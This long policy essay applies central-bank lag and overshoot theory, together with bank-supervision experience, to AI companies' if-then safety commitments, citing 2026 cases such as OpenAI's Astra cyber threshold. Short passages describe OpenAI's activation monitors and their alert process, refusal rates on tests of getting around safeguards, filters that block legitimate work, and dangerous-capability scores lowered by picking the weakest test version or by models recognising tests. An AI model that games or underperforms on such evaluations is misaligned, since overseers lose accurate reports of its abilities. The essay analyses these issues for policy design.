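| 8 September | Astra is rolling out in ChatGPT |

The first two dates come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the situation on 18 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the restart and the final assessment. The release dates come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), ITmedia NEWS's Japanese report *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) and WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026).

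The decision lag was about a day, as short as advocates of if-then commitments had hoped. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously slowed the release of one of its own models over cyber risks.

The effect lag also looks short, at 28 days from the finding to the first release, but this count leaves out earlier work. OpenAI had been strengthening its protections against cyber misuse since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. After the July incident, it had also begun to isolate its research systems from the internet. So when OpenAI learned what Astra could do, it had already done part of the work for unrelated reasons. Without the July incident, the work in August would probably have gone more slowly.

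OpenAI also had little or no buffer. Its first announcement was already about the Critical threshold, so the only way to keep the model from getting ahead of the safeguards was to hold it back. That worked for the release and some of the training, but not for the period before 6 August, when Astra may already have had the capability and OpenAI was not yet monitoring all of its training and testing.

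The new monitoring should shorten the next delay. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, whereas the problem in July took a week to discover. If an alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors, so with a fixed supply, about 83 percent (1/1.2) is left for the models. OpenAI has in effect accepted slightly slower research every day in return for a much shorter recognition lag.

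The terms of release also saved time. OpenAI gave full access to Astra's cyber abilities only to a small group that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It planned to admit more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme. For everyone else, it began with stricter safeguards than it ultimately intended. In a test of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the checks might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A developer can install a crude safeguard faster than a precise one, then refine it once people are using the model. In November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security research, with access for trusted defenders.

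### Security against the most capable states

Some safeguards have no completion date. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attacks they should stop, from those of amateurs at Level 1 to the top-priority operations of leading state cyber agencies at Security Level 5 (SL5). RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" and urged companies to start investing immediately.

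Sella Nevo, one of RAND's authors, later proposed a national programme to build secure AI data centres, in a piece for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Nevo wrote that if US security depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states tomorrow, the country would still be years from being able to do so, because no existing facility could both run the best models at full capacity and defend them against such attackers. The proposal has three stages: a feasibility study, small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them, and full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Each stage depends on what engineers learn in the one before, so there is a limit to how much extra money can speed up the programme. The pilot facilities could also house, in an emergency, a model that turned out to be dangerous after training.

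Work toward this level of protection has begun, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because these have to be planned years ahead. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) set out a design for facilities that would run finished models. Protecting secrets about how to train models from the most capable states could also take years of preparation and help from government, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

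These dates are too late for the commitments that depended on them. Anthropic's old policy was widely understood to require security against attacks by states once AI could dramatically speed up AI research. In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. He wrote that he saw no plausible way to achieve that level of security in time without pausing or doing something that would slow the company down as much. Nine months later, Anthropic declared its research threshold met, under a definition that had changed in the meantime. The target date for SL5 was then still one to three years away, and the 2028 date is a goal rather than a forecast.

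### How long laws take

Governments decide more slowly than companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that even governments' early moves on AI were at least a year behind the technology. He pointed out that models could hardly program four years earlier, and now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The Act became law in August 2024, and the Commission could first fine the developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission proposed the Act, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the process. California's process took almost two years. A state senator introduced a bill in February 2024, the governor vetoed it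 that September, and a milder successor, SB 53, came into force in January 2026.

Legislators can move much faster when they agree. In 2008 Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the banks two weeks after the Treasury asked for it. But they agreed because of a financial panic, and a law that takes a catastrophe to pass comes too late to prevent it.

Passing the law earlier also has a drawback. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have added paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic and others mostly asked for transparency rules instead, to gather evidence and allow a faster response later. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence was clear enough to require outside testing and let the government block dangerous models.

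Such a power would remove much of the delay, because legislators would have voted before the danger appeared, as in Friedman's automatic budget. The remaining delay would be the time an agency needs to reach a finding and defend it in court.

### Which delays preparation can shorten

A long delay can do little harm if the work can start early. How large a buffer needs to be depends on how much of the work has to wait until the dangerous model exists.

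| Delay | Length so far | Can the work start before the danger appears? |
|---|---|---|
| Building filters and ordinary security | At least a year at Anthropic | Yes, nearly all of it |
| Moving research to safer systems | Several weeks at OpenAI | Yes, if engineers build them that way from the start |
| Security against the most capable states | Years, with no completion date | Yes, but someone has to pay long before the need is certain |
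| Legislation | About two to five years | Partly, by granting powers in advance |
| Testing the safeguards on the finished model | Probably weeks | No |
| Repairing weaknesses found after release | Days to weeks each time | No |

A central bank has no equivalent of the first three rows. It can announce a rate rise early, but it cannot make rents and wage contracts expire sooner. Most of its effect lag is therefore outside its control, while an AI developer controls a large part of its own effect lag. This difference is an inference from the two records, and it favours if-then commitments, provided developers use the time they have.

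Preparing in advance allows a higher trigger, which means fewer false alarms. In the earlier invented example, models gained 2 points a month towards a threshold of 60, and a total lag of six months, four of them for building, put the highest safe trigger at 48. If engineers do three months of the building in advance, the lag falls to three months and the trigger can rise to 54. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the same preparation raises the trigger from 36 to 48, which is twice the increase.

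Someone still has to decide when to prepare, and for what. Karnofsky thinks the limits on outgoing data were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic concentrated so much on them and on the model weights that it neglected many small, dull improvements that would have made it safer against all kinds of attack. Preparing for one named danger can occupy staff who would have dealt with another. General measures, such as isolated test systems and good records of what models do, are a safer choice because they also help with dangers that nobody has listed.

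The delays in the last two rows of the table are the hardest to deal with. A red team can practise on an older model, as Anthropic did when it ran its bounty programme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before launching Opus 4. But it cannot know how a new model will respond to attacks until the model exists, so the developer needs either a buffer or the willingness to hold the model back until the tests are done. Users will also find weaknesses that the red team missed, so the developer needs a way to restrict or withdraw a model that people are already using.

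## Which is worse, acting too late or too strongly

A decision-maker who fears being late may respond with more force. Economists illustrate the danger with the "fool in the shower", an image usually credited to Friedman. The water is cold, so the fool turns the tap towards hot. Nothing happens at first because the pipes are long, so he turns it further and is scalded when the hot water arrives.

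### How delay produces overshoot

The simplest model of this problem has one gap and one rule. The gap might be the distance between inflation and its target, or between the safeguards a model has and those it needs. Each month the decision-maker removes a share k of the gap, but works from a reading that is t months old:

monthly change in the gap = −k × (the gap t months ago)

The result is the same if the reading is fresh but the action takes t months to work, so t can stand for the total lag. What happens next depends only on k × t, as Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out:

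- If k × t is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the gap closes without overshoot.
- If it is between 0.37 and π/2, or about 1.57, the gap swings back and forth past zero, but the swings shrink.
- If it is above 1.57, the swings grow.

Wang (2014), in *On the Instability and Critical Damping Conditions*, derives both limits with school mathematics. For the first, suppose the gap shrinks smoothly at a rate s. Putting that into the equation gives

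(s × t) × e^(−s × t) = k × t.

The left side has a maximum of 1/e, which it reaches when s × t is 1. If k × t is larger than that, no smooth decline fits the equation, so the gap must overshoot. At the second limit, the swings stay the same size and each full swing lasts four times the delay, according to *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (2026), which uses the same equation.

With a 12-month delay, the limits are about 3 percent (0.37/12) and 13 percent (1.57/12) of the gap per month. The table starts from a gap that has been 100 for a year.

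| Share corrected each month | k × t | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 0.36 | Half remains after 17 months; no overshoot |
| 5 percent | 0.6 | Reaches zero after 23 months, then overshoots by 12 |
| 10 percent | 1.2 | Reaches zero after 10 months, overshoots by 70, then swings back to 46 |
| 15 percent | 1.8 | Reaches zero after 7 months, overshoots by 130, then swings back to 157 |

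At 10 percent, the gap closes after ten months. But the decision-maker still sees readings from before the correction began, and keeps removing 10 points a month. By month 12 the gap is 20 points in the opposite direction, and it keeps widening until month 22, when the readings show zero.

Most real policies take effect gradually. Haskovec reports that if the delays follow an exponential pattern, with many short ones and a few very long ones, overshoot begins once k times the average delay passes 0.25. With an average delay of 12 months, this happens when k exceeds about 2 percent a month. With exponential delays, though, the swings always die out.

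The decision-maker in the model ignores corrections that are already under way. A decision-maker who kept track of them would know after ten months that they added up to 100, and would stop. Svensson's central bank does something similar when it aims at its own forecast, which is why it can act strongly at first without overshooting.

Correcting slowly also leaves a lasting shortfall if the safeguards needed keep rising. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that models gain 2 points a month and the safeguards they need rise at the same rate. A developer that closes 3 percent of the shortfall each month never catches up. The shortfall settles at about 67 points, where 3 percent of it equals the 2 points of monthly growth. At 6 percent a month, it settles at about 33 points. Correcting by 6 percent a month causes overshoot with a 12-month lag, but is just weak enough to avoid it with a six-month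 lag. A developer that halves its lag can therefore correct twice as strongly without overshooting.

### Brainard's smaller step

A record of past corrections is useful only if the decision-maker knows how strong each one is. In 1967 the economist William Brainard asked what to do when that strength is uncertain. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, explains the result. The policymaker wants to close a gap and dislikes misses in proportion to their square, whichever side they fall on. Leaving out shocks that no policy can affect, the expected loss is

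(gap − average effect × step)² + (standard deviation of the effect × step)²

The first part is the miss on average. The second is the extra uncertainty that the policy itself creates, which grows with the size of the step. The loss is smallest when

step = gap / (average effect + variance of the effect / average effect).

If the average effect is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the best step is 1/1.25, or 80 percent of the full one. For a gap of 1, the full step has an expected loss of 0.25, all of it from uncertainty. The 80 percent step reduces the loss from uncertainty to 0.16. It also leaves a fifth of the gap open on average, which adds 0.04, for a total of 0.20. Doing nothing has a loss of 1, so most of the benefit comes from acting at all, and caution adds only a little.

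Central bankers like this result. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, said that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Brainard's result concerns doubt about the strength of the instrument, but Barlevy points out that people often cite it as if it recommended caution about everything. Doubt about future shocks doesn't change the best step, because the step doesn't affect those shocks.

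Applied to AI, the formula implies that a developer should install weaker safeguards when it is unsure how well they work. That seems wrong because the formula gives equal weight to overshooting and undershooting the target.

### When uncertainty calls for a stronger step

Suppose a safeguard's strength is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal odds, which matches the average and standard deviation above. The next table (a new calculation, not Brainard's) shows the best step when too little protection is worse than too much.

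| How much worse a shortfall is than an equal excess | Best step, as a share of the full one |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 80 percent |
| 3 times | 100 percent |
| 10 times | 137 percent |
| 100 times | 189 percent |

At 200 percent, the safeguard would be enough even if it turned out to be the weak kind. The same uncertainty that justified a smaller step now justifies one almost twice the normal size.

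Economists have found other exceptions without changing the loss. If officials don't know how long a burst of inflation will last, reacting too weakly to a long one is worse than reacting too strongly to a short one, because the error repeats month after month. Economists at the Banque de France also point out that the public can learn that a central bank is cautious. Firms then expect more inflation and raise their prices further. In their basic model, the bank ends up raising rates as much as it would have without caution, but inflation is further from the target. If people learn slowly, the bank can begin gently but must eventually raise rates just as much. Similarly, AI companies might invest less in safeguards if they expected a regulator to hold back.

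Under a different approach, robust control, policymakers choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, without needing probabilities. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, applied it to a small model of the US economy and found that it usually, but not always, led to stronger action. Barlevy shows why robust control can favor stronger or weaker action. If the strength of a policy is between 0.5 and 1.5, the robust choice is the full step. If it is between 0.25 and 1.25, so that the policy is more likely to fall short, the robust choice is 133 percent of that step. But if the policy might push in the wrong direction, the robust choice is to do nothing.

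The last case applies to only some AI measures. Better security for model weights almost certainly reduces the danger, so only the size of the effect is in doubt. A pause by one company might reduce the danger, as Häggström believes, or increase it by giving the lead to a less careful rival, as Amodei fears. Under the worst-case standard, a company that took both possibilities seriously would not pause alone. This shows a weakness of the standard as much as of pauses, since a tiny change in what one considers possible can change its recommendation from full action to none.

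*Monetary policy and uncertainty*, a 1999 Bank of England article, reasonably argues that doubt about the strength of an instrument or the accuracy of the data usually favours a smaller response, but that deeper doubt about how the economy works may favour a larger one.

### The European Central Bank in 2011

In a well-known case, the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area, raised them at the wrong moment. In March 2011 inflation was 2.6 percent, above the ECB's target of just below 2 percent. Energy prices had risen, the economy had just grown by 0.8 percent in a quarter, and officials worried that firms and workers would come to expect higher inflation. The ECB raised its main rate from 1 to 1.25 percent in April and to 1.5 percent in July.

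By mid-July the debt crisis that had begun in Greece was getting worse. Banks cut back their lending, governments cut spending, and in the last quarter of the year the euro area entered its second recession in four years. On 3 November Draghi chaired the ECB's rate-setting council for the first time, and it lowered the rate by a quarter of a point. In Draghi and Constâncio (2011), *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*, he said that inflation would probably stay above 2 percent for some months and then decline, so the ECB was now acting on its forecast. In December it reversed the rest of the earlier increase.

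The Star's *The European Central Bank should get over itself* (2017) says that the ECB "jumped the gun". Hartmann and Smets (2018), two of the ECB's own economists, find instead that the rate rises fitted the strong forecasts of early 2011 but came somewhat late. Both views can be right, because a rise that suited the economy in the winter no longer suited it by the summer. The July rise also came only three months after the April one, far too soon to see the first one's effects.

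The rises probably did not cause the recession. They were small, and by the usual estimates of the lag, most of their effect would have come after the ECB had reversed them. The debt crisis was a much larger cause. Hartmann and Smets are more critical of a rise in July 2008, which the ECB made even though its own forecasts for growth and inflation were falling. The ECB began to reverse it three months later, after the US investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

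Officials can quickly reverse a mistaken rate rise, but the memory of it may make them slower to act the next time. While the ECB still expected the inflation of 2021 to fade, the Martens Centre's *Atoning for Past Mistakes is not a Monetary Policy Strategy* argued that the bank was keeping rates low partly out of regret over raising them in 2011. The ECB did not raise rates until July 2022, four months after the Fed. It is hard to tell how much regret contributed to the delay, since most forecasters also wrongly expected inflation to fade.

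### What overshoot means for AI

The most common overshoot in AI is probably a filter that blocks useful work. If a filter wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless requests, and users send 100 million of them a day, it makes 100,000 such mistakes daily. Some of the blocked work protects people, so a filter can be too strict even for someone who cares only about safety. Vaccine researchers ask about viruses, for example, and security staff ask how attacks work. OpenAI gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models' cyber abilities for this reason.

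A pause can continue after the reason for it is gone. Whoever ends it will be blamed if an accident follows, while the people who would have benefited from the model may never learn what they missed. This pressure to prolong a pause is likely to affect a regulator more than a company, which loses revenue every week it holds a model back. Left to themselves, companies will probably end pauses too early and governments too late.

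False alarms also reduce trust. If the trigger is low, most alarms may be false. A government that had twice stopped releases over a danger that never appeared would struggle to stop them a third time, even if the third danger was real. Saying beforehand how many false alarms to expect would help, as would keeping the first response small enough that people will tolerate the false ones.

### Would progress rebound after a pause?

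During a pause, companies may keep buying chips and researchers may keep having ideas, all of which they can use when the pause ends. The AI Futures Project describes unused computing power as "dry tinder" that could lead to very fast progress once an international agreement breaks down, so its plan for such an agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction". It considers this less important for limits within one country, which it expects to be shorter. But even if a government made companies use all their computing power to serve customers, they might prepare training data for later use, and their researchers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

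A rebound would also shorten the warning. Suppose that models gain 2 points a month, that a pause lasts six months, and that progress then runs at 4 points a month until models catch up to where they would have been without the pause, which takes another six months. As in the earlier example, a developer with a six-month lag needs a buffer of 24 points at the faster pace, up from 12. If it kept the 12-point buffer, its safeguards would arrive three months late.

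There are reasons to expect a smaller rebound than this. Chips that serve customers during a pause are not idle, and they wear out and become outdated. Companies that can't release new models may earn less and order fewer chips. Some research has to happen in sequence because each experiment depends on the last, so extra computing power cannot recover all the lost time.

There is little direct evidence. OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 lasted only weeks, too short to build much reserve, and nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without them. In an older case from biology, leading scientists asked their colleagues in 1974 to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Most of that work resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and by 1978 researchers had made bacteria produce human insulin.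 That was fast progress, but the field was new and would probably have grown quickly anyway.

After a long pause, a partial rebound seems likely and a complete one unlikely. Even after a complete rebound, developers would still have the safeguards they had built during the pause. The case for a pause therefore depends heavily on what people do during it.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Central banks can repair most mistakes in monetary policy. The ECB reversed its 2011 interest rate rises within eight months. Recessions do lasting damage to some of the people who lose their jobs, but economies recover. By contrast, nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them, or undo a pandemic that a model helped someone to start.

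Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how bad the damage could get before anyone stops it. Suppose a new model would bring 1 unit of benefit a month and has a 1 percent chance of having a hidden dangerous ability. Three more months of tests would sacrifice 3 units of benefit and have an 80 percent chance of finding the ability if it exists. If the developer could withdraw the model quickly and limit the damage to 100 units, the tests would prevent an average loss of only 0.8 units and would not be worth the delay. If nobody could stop the damage before it reached 10,000 units, the tests would prevent an average loss of 80 units, which would justify the delay.

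Irreversible harm also rules out learning by trial and error. A central bank can raise rates, see the effect and adjust. The AI Futures Project argues that outside assessors must estimate AI risk in advance, because a review afterward is no use when a single failure is final. Its example limit, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company each month, is far looser than the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for instance, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three AI companies each ran the 1 percent risk for a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30 percent. The group calls the limit "enormously high" and proposes it only because it thinks unrestricted development would be more dangerous.

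A decision-maker should also act strongly when it may not get another chance. In the autumn of 2008 the Fed cut its rate almost to zero within months. Jefferson says officials had an extra reason to move fast because they knew they might have little room to cut later. An AI developer is in a similar position before its model is released or stolen, while it can still restrict it. Jefferson concludes that in a crisis a promise to do "whatever it takes" will probably work better than a promise of cautious steps. Draghi, who recommended tiny steps in a dark room, himself promised "whatever it takes" in July 2012 to calm the euro crisis. Borrowing costs in the countries at risk fell soon after the ECB announced a programme to back up his promise.

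But stopping can do permanent harm too. People may die of a disease while a useful model is on hold, and a careful company that loses its lead may never regain it. Irreversibility alone therefore can't settle the question, and we also need to estimate the size and likelihood of the harm on each side. For narrow safeguards against weapons or theft, acting too late is clearly worse, because the burden is modest and developers can loosen the safeguards later. The answer is less clear for a halt to all development, which would impose a much larger burden and might not reduce the danger at all if only one company stopped.

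### Designs that limit both errors

Better designs can reduce the risk of both errors, though each design has a weakness.

| Design | How it helps against acting too late | How it helps against acting too strongly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small early steps | The first step needs little evidence | A mistaken step does little damage | Too slow if the danger grows quickly |
| An end date | People agree sooner to something temporary | The measure does not continue out of habit | The danger may outlast the date |
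| Separate exit conditions | One good test result cannot remove a safeguard | People know what would justify lifting it | Hard to write before anyone understands the danger |
| Scheduled reviews | Someone has to look even if nothing has gone wrong | Someone has to defend each measure again | Can become routine |

The AI Futures Project's plan for safety research is an example of how small steps could work. Companies would first have to devote about 5 percent of their computing power to published safety research, so little would be lost even if they misused all of it. Officials would correct the rules and then raise the share to perhaps 25 percent. Small steps work as long as the effect of each is visible before the next is needed. If progress is too fast for that, developers have to take the early steps well below the threshold and have a full response ready for the trigger.

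The important choice in setting an end date is what happens if nobody decides in time. A limit on a popular feature can lapse, but a safeguard against permanent harm should stay until a named person signs an order to remove it. A fixed public date also lets every company have its chips and data ready for the day a pause ends, which makes a rebound more likely. Lifting the pause in stages would reduce that problem.

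Exit conditions should differ from entry conditions so that a safeguard isn't repeatedly switched on and off, just as a thermostat avoids constant switching by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Suppose a safeguard starts when a model scores 48 or more and stops when it scores less. If the model's true level is 48 and each test has an error with a standard deviation of 2 points, each new test has a 50 percent chance of removing the safeguard. If the score must fall below 44 to remove it, the chance is about 2 percent.

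The comparison with a thermostat is limited because rooms cool down, but AI models rarely lose an ability. A developer will usually need a different reason to lift a safeguard. A more accurate test might show that the model never had the capability, a better safeguard might make the old one unnecessary, or defences outside the company might have improved. The AI Futures Project similarly treats a full pause as a stopgap, which the government would impose quickly and lift once it had put in place limits that let training resume safely.

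Reviews should be timed to match the effect lag. If a safeguard takes four months to work, reviewers who check after one month will see little change and may add a second safeguard they don't need. They should start by listing the measures already under way and what each is expected to do, then schedule the next regular review for when those effects are due. An incident should still bring the review forward. Reviewers need the power to tighten measures as well as loosen them, or companies will learn that they can just wait for the measures to be loosened.

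## Where the comparison with central banks fails, and what bank supervision adds

Even if all the evidence about interest rates is sound, it may be a poor guide to AI. Central banks correct the same variable repeatedly, can undo most of their mistakes, decide alone for a whole economy, and have decades of data. AI developers have none of these advantages. A trigger that looked sound before anyone announced it may also fail once companies have a reason to avoid setting it off. Neither literature addresses which lessons still apply despite these differences, so any answer is an inference.

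### A threshold that models may cross only once

Inflation crosses its target in both directions many times during a central banker's career, but AI capability mostly rises, so models may cross a given threshold only once.

This weakens arguments that rely on errors cancelling out. Svensson's central bank can be too tight one year and too loose the next and still do well on average, but a developer whose safeguards come three months late for a dangerous model gains nothing from having been three months early with the previous one. The warnings about overshoot are also somewhat weaker, because if models gain 2 points a month, as in the earlier example, safeguards that are 12 points too strict today will be the right strength in six months. The case for acting as soon as nobody can rule out a danger is stronger, because there may be no second attempt. The minimum buffer stays the same, since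 it depends only on the speed of progress and the total lag.

But "once" is a slight exaggeration. In 2026 OpenAI found that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met. Developers can learn from both cases before the next threshold is reached, although practice with hacking tools may not help much with biology.

A central bank can reverse a rate rise at its next meeting, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been copied. This weakens the case for Greenspan's approach of taking a small step and watching what happens, at least when the step is releasing a model, and strengthens the case for testing before release. Small steps still make sense for most safeguards, because a developer can loosen a filter about as easily as a central bank can cut its rate.

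### Several rivals and very few dates

When the Fed raises its rate, borrowing costs rise across the economy, and no competitor offers a lower policy rate for the dollar. But if one AI developer holds back a model, its rivals carry on. Independence would therefore protect an AI company's promise less well than it protects a central bank's. This difference weakens the lessons about making promises believable, and it is why some companies make their pledges depend on competitors. It also strengthens the case for limits that apply to all developers. It does not affect how long a company takes to discover what its own model can do.

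Rivals also raise the standard each developer must meet. Suppose five developers approach the same threshold, each with a buffer wide enough to be in time in 95 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are in time is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. For that chance to be 95 percent, each developer must be in time in 99 percent of cases. This raises the 1.64 in the earlier safety margin formula to 2.32 and increases the margin by about 40 percent.

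The formula also assumes that the developer knows how much its lags vary. Havránek and Rusnák had 198 estimates of the monetary lag, but for AI only two responses have well-documented dates. A developer that estimates the average and spread from three past responses needs a margin of about 3.4 standard deviations instead of 1.64. With ten responses, it needs about 1.9.

The shortage of data makes any precise calculation of a buffer less reliable, and it gives more reason to heed Friedman's warning about relying on knowledge we don't have. Preparing in advance is still good advice because it shortens the lag, however long the lag is. More data may help less than we would hope, since even those 198 estimates did not settle the length of the monetary lag.

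### How a published threshold changes behaviour

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that even plentiful past data can be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so when it adopts a new policy, they decide differently, and patterns from the old data may no longer hold. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

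His best-known target was the belief that a government could buy higher output and employment with permanently higher inflation. In one of his models, a firm sees the price of its own product rise. If customers want more of the product, the firm should produce more. If all prices are rising, it has no reason to. The firm can't tell which is happening, so it relies on experience:

output above normal = b × w × (price level − expected price level)

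w = variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

Here b measures how strongly firms respond to a better price, and w is the share of a surprise that they attribute to their own market. If the two variances are equal, w is one half. If the government then tries to raise output with bursts of inflation, and the variance of the general price level triples, w falls to a quarter and each surprise has half its former effect. If the government instead keeps inflation steadily higher, firms come to expect it and the gain in output disappears. In both cases the old data had shown a dependable trade-off between inflation and output.

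Lucas accepted that the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well, but this did not show that they could be used to compare policies.

Forecasts of AI progress have the same weakness. Suppose models have gained 2 points a month for two years, and a developer then announces that it will pause when a model scores 48. That record comes from a time when a score of 48 had no consequences. Staff may now aim for 47, build several narrow models instead of a general one, or hurry to finish a training run before the rule applies. Rivals may speed up if they expect a pause.

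The Lucas critique therefore weakens forecasts based on past trends, especially near a threshold that triggers a severe response. It doesn't change how long engineers need to build a safeguard. It also strengthens the case for clear, stable rules, because Lucas thought policymakers could predict people's responses to a policy only if people understood it, which meant taking citizens "into their confidence".

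Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once officials use it for control. This happened in Britain in the 1970s, when the Bank of England at times penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, under a scheme known as the corset. Banks responded by arranging credit that did not appear on their balance sheets, so the measured money supply grew more slowly than it otherwise would have. When the scheme ended in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books and the measured money supply jumped.

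A company may prefer a low score on a test for a dangerous ability, whereas developers want a high score on most AI benchmarks. The company can get a low score without cheating. If staff could defend any of five versions of a test, each with an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and they report the lowest result, that result will be 2.3 points too low on average. If scores rise by 2 points a month, this hides more than a month of progress. Models that recognise tests can distort the score further, even if nobody at the company wants them to.

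Goodhart's law makes any trigger based on a single score less reliable, which strengthens the case for outside testers and a second, different measure. It barely affects a fixed waiting period, because that ends on a set date.

Lucas's argument favours telling everyone how a rule works, while Goodhart's law is a reason not to reveal the exact test. A developer can partly satisfy both by publishing the capability and the promised response, keeping the test questions private, and deciding beforehand which version of the test counts.

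### What happened when US banks fell below the line

Bank supervision is in some ways closer to if-then commitments than monetary policy is. It applies thresholds to many competing firms, and the firms know where the thresholds are.

The most important of these thresholds concern capital, which is roughly what a bank's owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses before depositors, or the fund that insures them, lose anything. Until the early 1990s, US supervisors had wide discretion over banks short of capital and preferred to work with them informally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at 72 such cases. Its report *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that in about half of them, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of the shortage.

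Congress responded that year with a system called prompt corrective action. A bank whose capital falls below 8 percent of its assets, weighted by risk, must submit a plan to restore it. Below 6 percent the restrictions tighten. Once a bank's tangible equity, a stricter measure of capital, falls to 2 percent of its total assets, supervisors must generally close it within 90 days. (Banks must meet other capital ratios too.)

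The 2008 financial crisis was the system's first serious test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked the 569 banks that fell below its capital thresholds between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Situation in September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still short of capital or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
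| Open, with enough capital and off the problem list | 30 |

All 270 failures caused losses to the fund. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without crossing the threshold. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the system reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points of assets, too little to distinguish from chance.

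The main problem was that capital falls only when a bank records a loss, which happens after borrowers stop paying. In early 2008, before most of the failures in 2009 and 2010, bad loans and repossessed property made up 4.5 percent of assets at the banks that later failed and 1.3 percent at healthy ones. Many banks also deteriorated so fast that they skipped the first trigger. Of the 270 banks, 108 were already in one of the two worst categories when the system first caught them. An AI model tested every six months could also skip the first trigger by advancing too far between tests.

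Supervisors often identified troubled banks well before they failed but were slow to act. Among 252 failed banks, 82.5 percent had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share later fell to about 22 percent.

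So supervisors held back when they had discretion, even though they had the information early, and the trigger forced them to act only when banks were often beyond saving. The 631-day figure somewhat overstates the missed opportunity because it covers only banks that failed. If supervisors had acted forcefully against every bank on a watch list, they would also have acted against some that would have recovered anyway.

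The thresholds did some good. Officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay above them. This is a beneficial example of the Lucas critique, since the rule changes behaviour even at banks that never trigger it. The 90-day deadline also gives the insurer time to find buyers, but the threat of closure can deter investors who might have rescued a bank.

In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on signs other than capital, such as the quality of a bank's loans. Regulators considered the idea but did not adopt it, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation*, a preliminary review of the March 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures—Here's Our Roadmap for Improving Bank Oversight* (2025) notes that both banks had strong capital in 2022. Yet Silicon Valley Bank's assets had grown by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, while the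 median growth at similar banks was 33 percent. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reported an estimated loss to the insurance fund of $22.5 billion from the two failures. By February 2026, Congress had still not required triggers other than capital.

One remedy that doesn't require a better indicator is to escalate concerns that remain uncorrected after a set period. In August 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervised Signature, told its examiners to consider escalating any concern that a bank had not corrected by the end of an examination cycle. Officials intend to make this escalation mandatory. Under a similar AI commitment, a concern that staff raise about a model could go automatically to the board or a regulator if it is still open after the next round of tests, without anyone having to decide that the danger had become serious enough.

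Banks are still an easier case than AI. GAO could check the thresholds against 295 failures, and an insurance fund covered the losses.

### A buffer for normal times

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from many countries, introduced the countercyclical capital buffer. National authorities make banks hold extra capital while lending is booming, then let them use it in a downturn. Authorities announce an increase up to 12 months ahead but can lower the buffer immediately (Basel Committee, *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer*, 2024).

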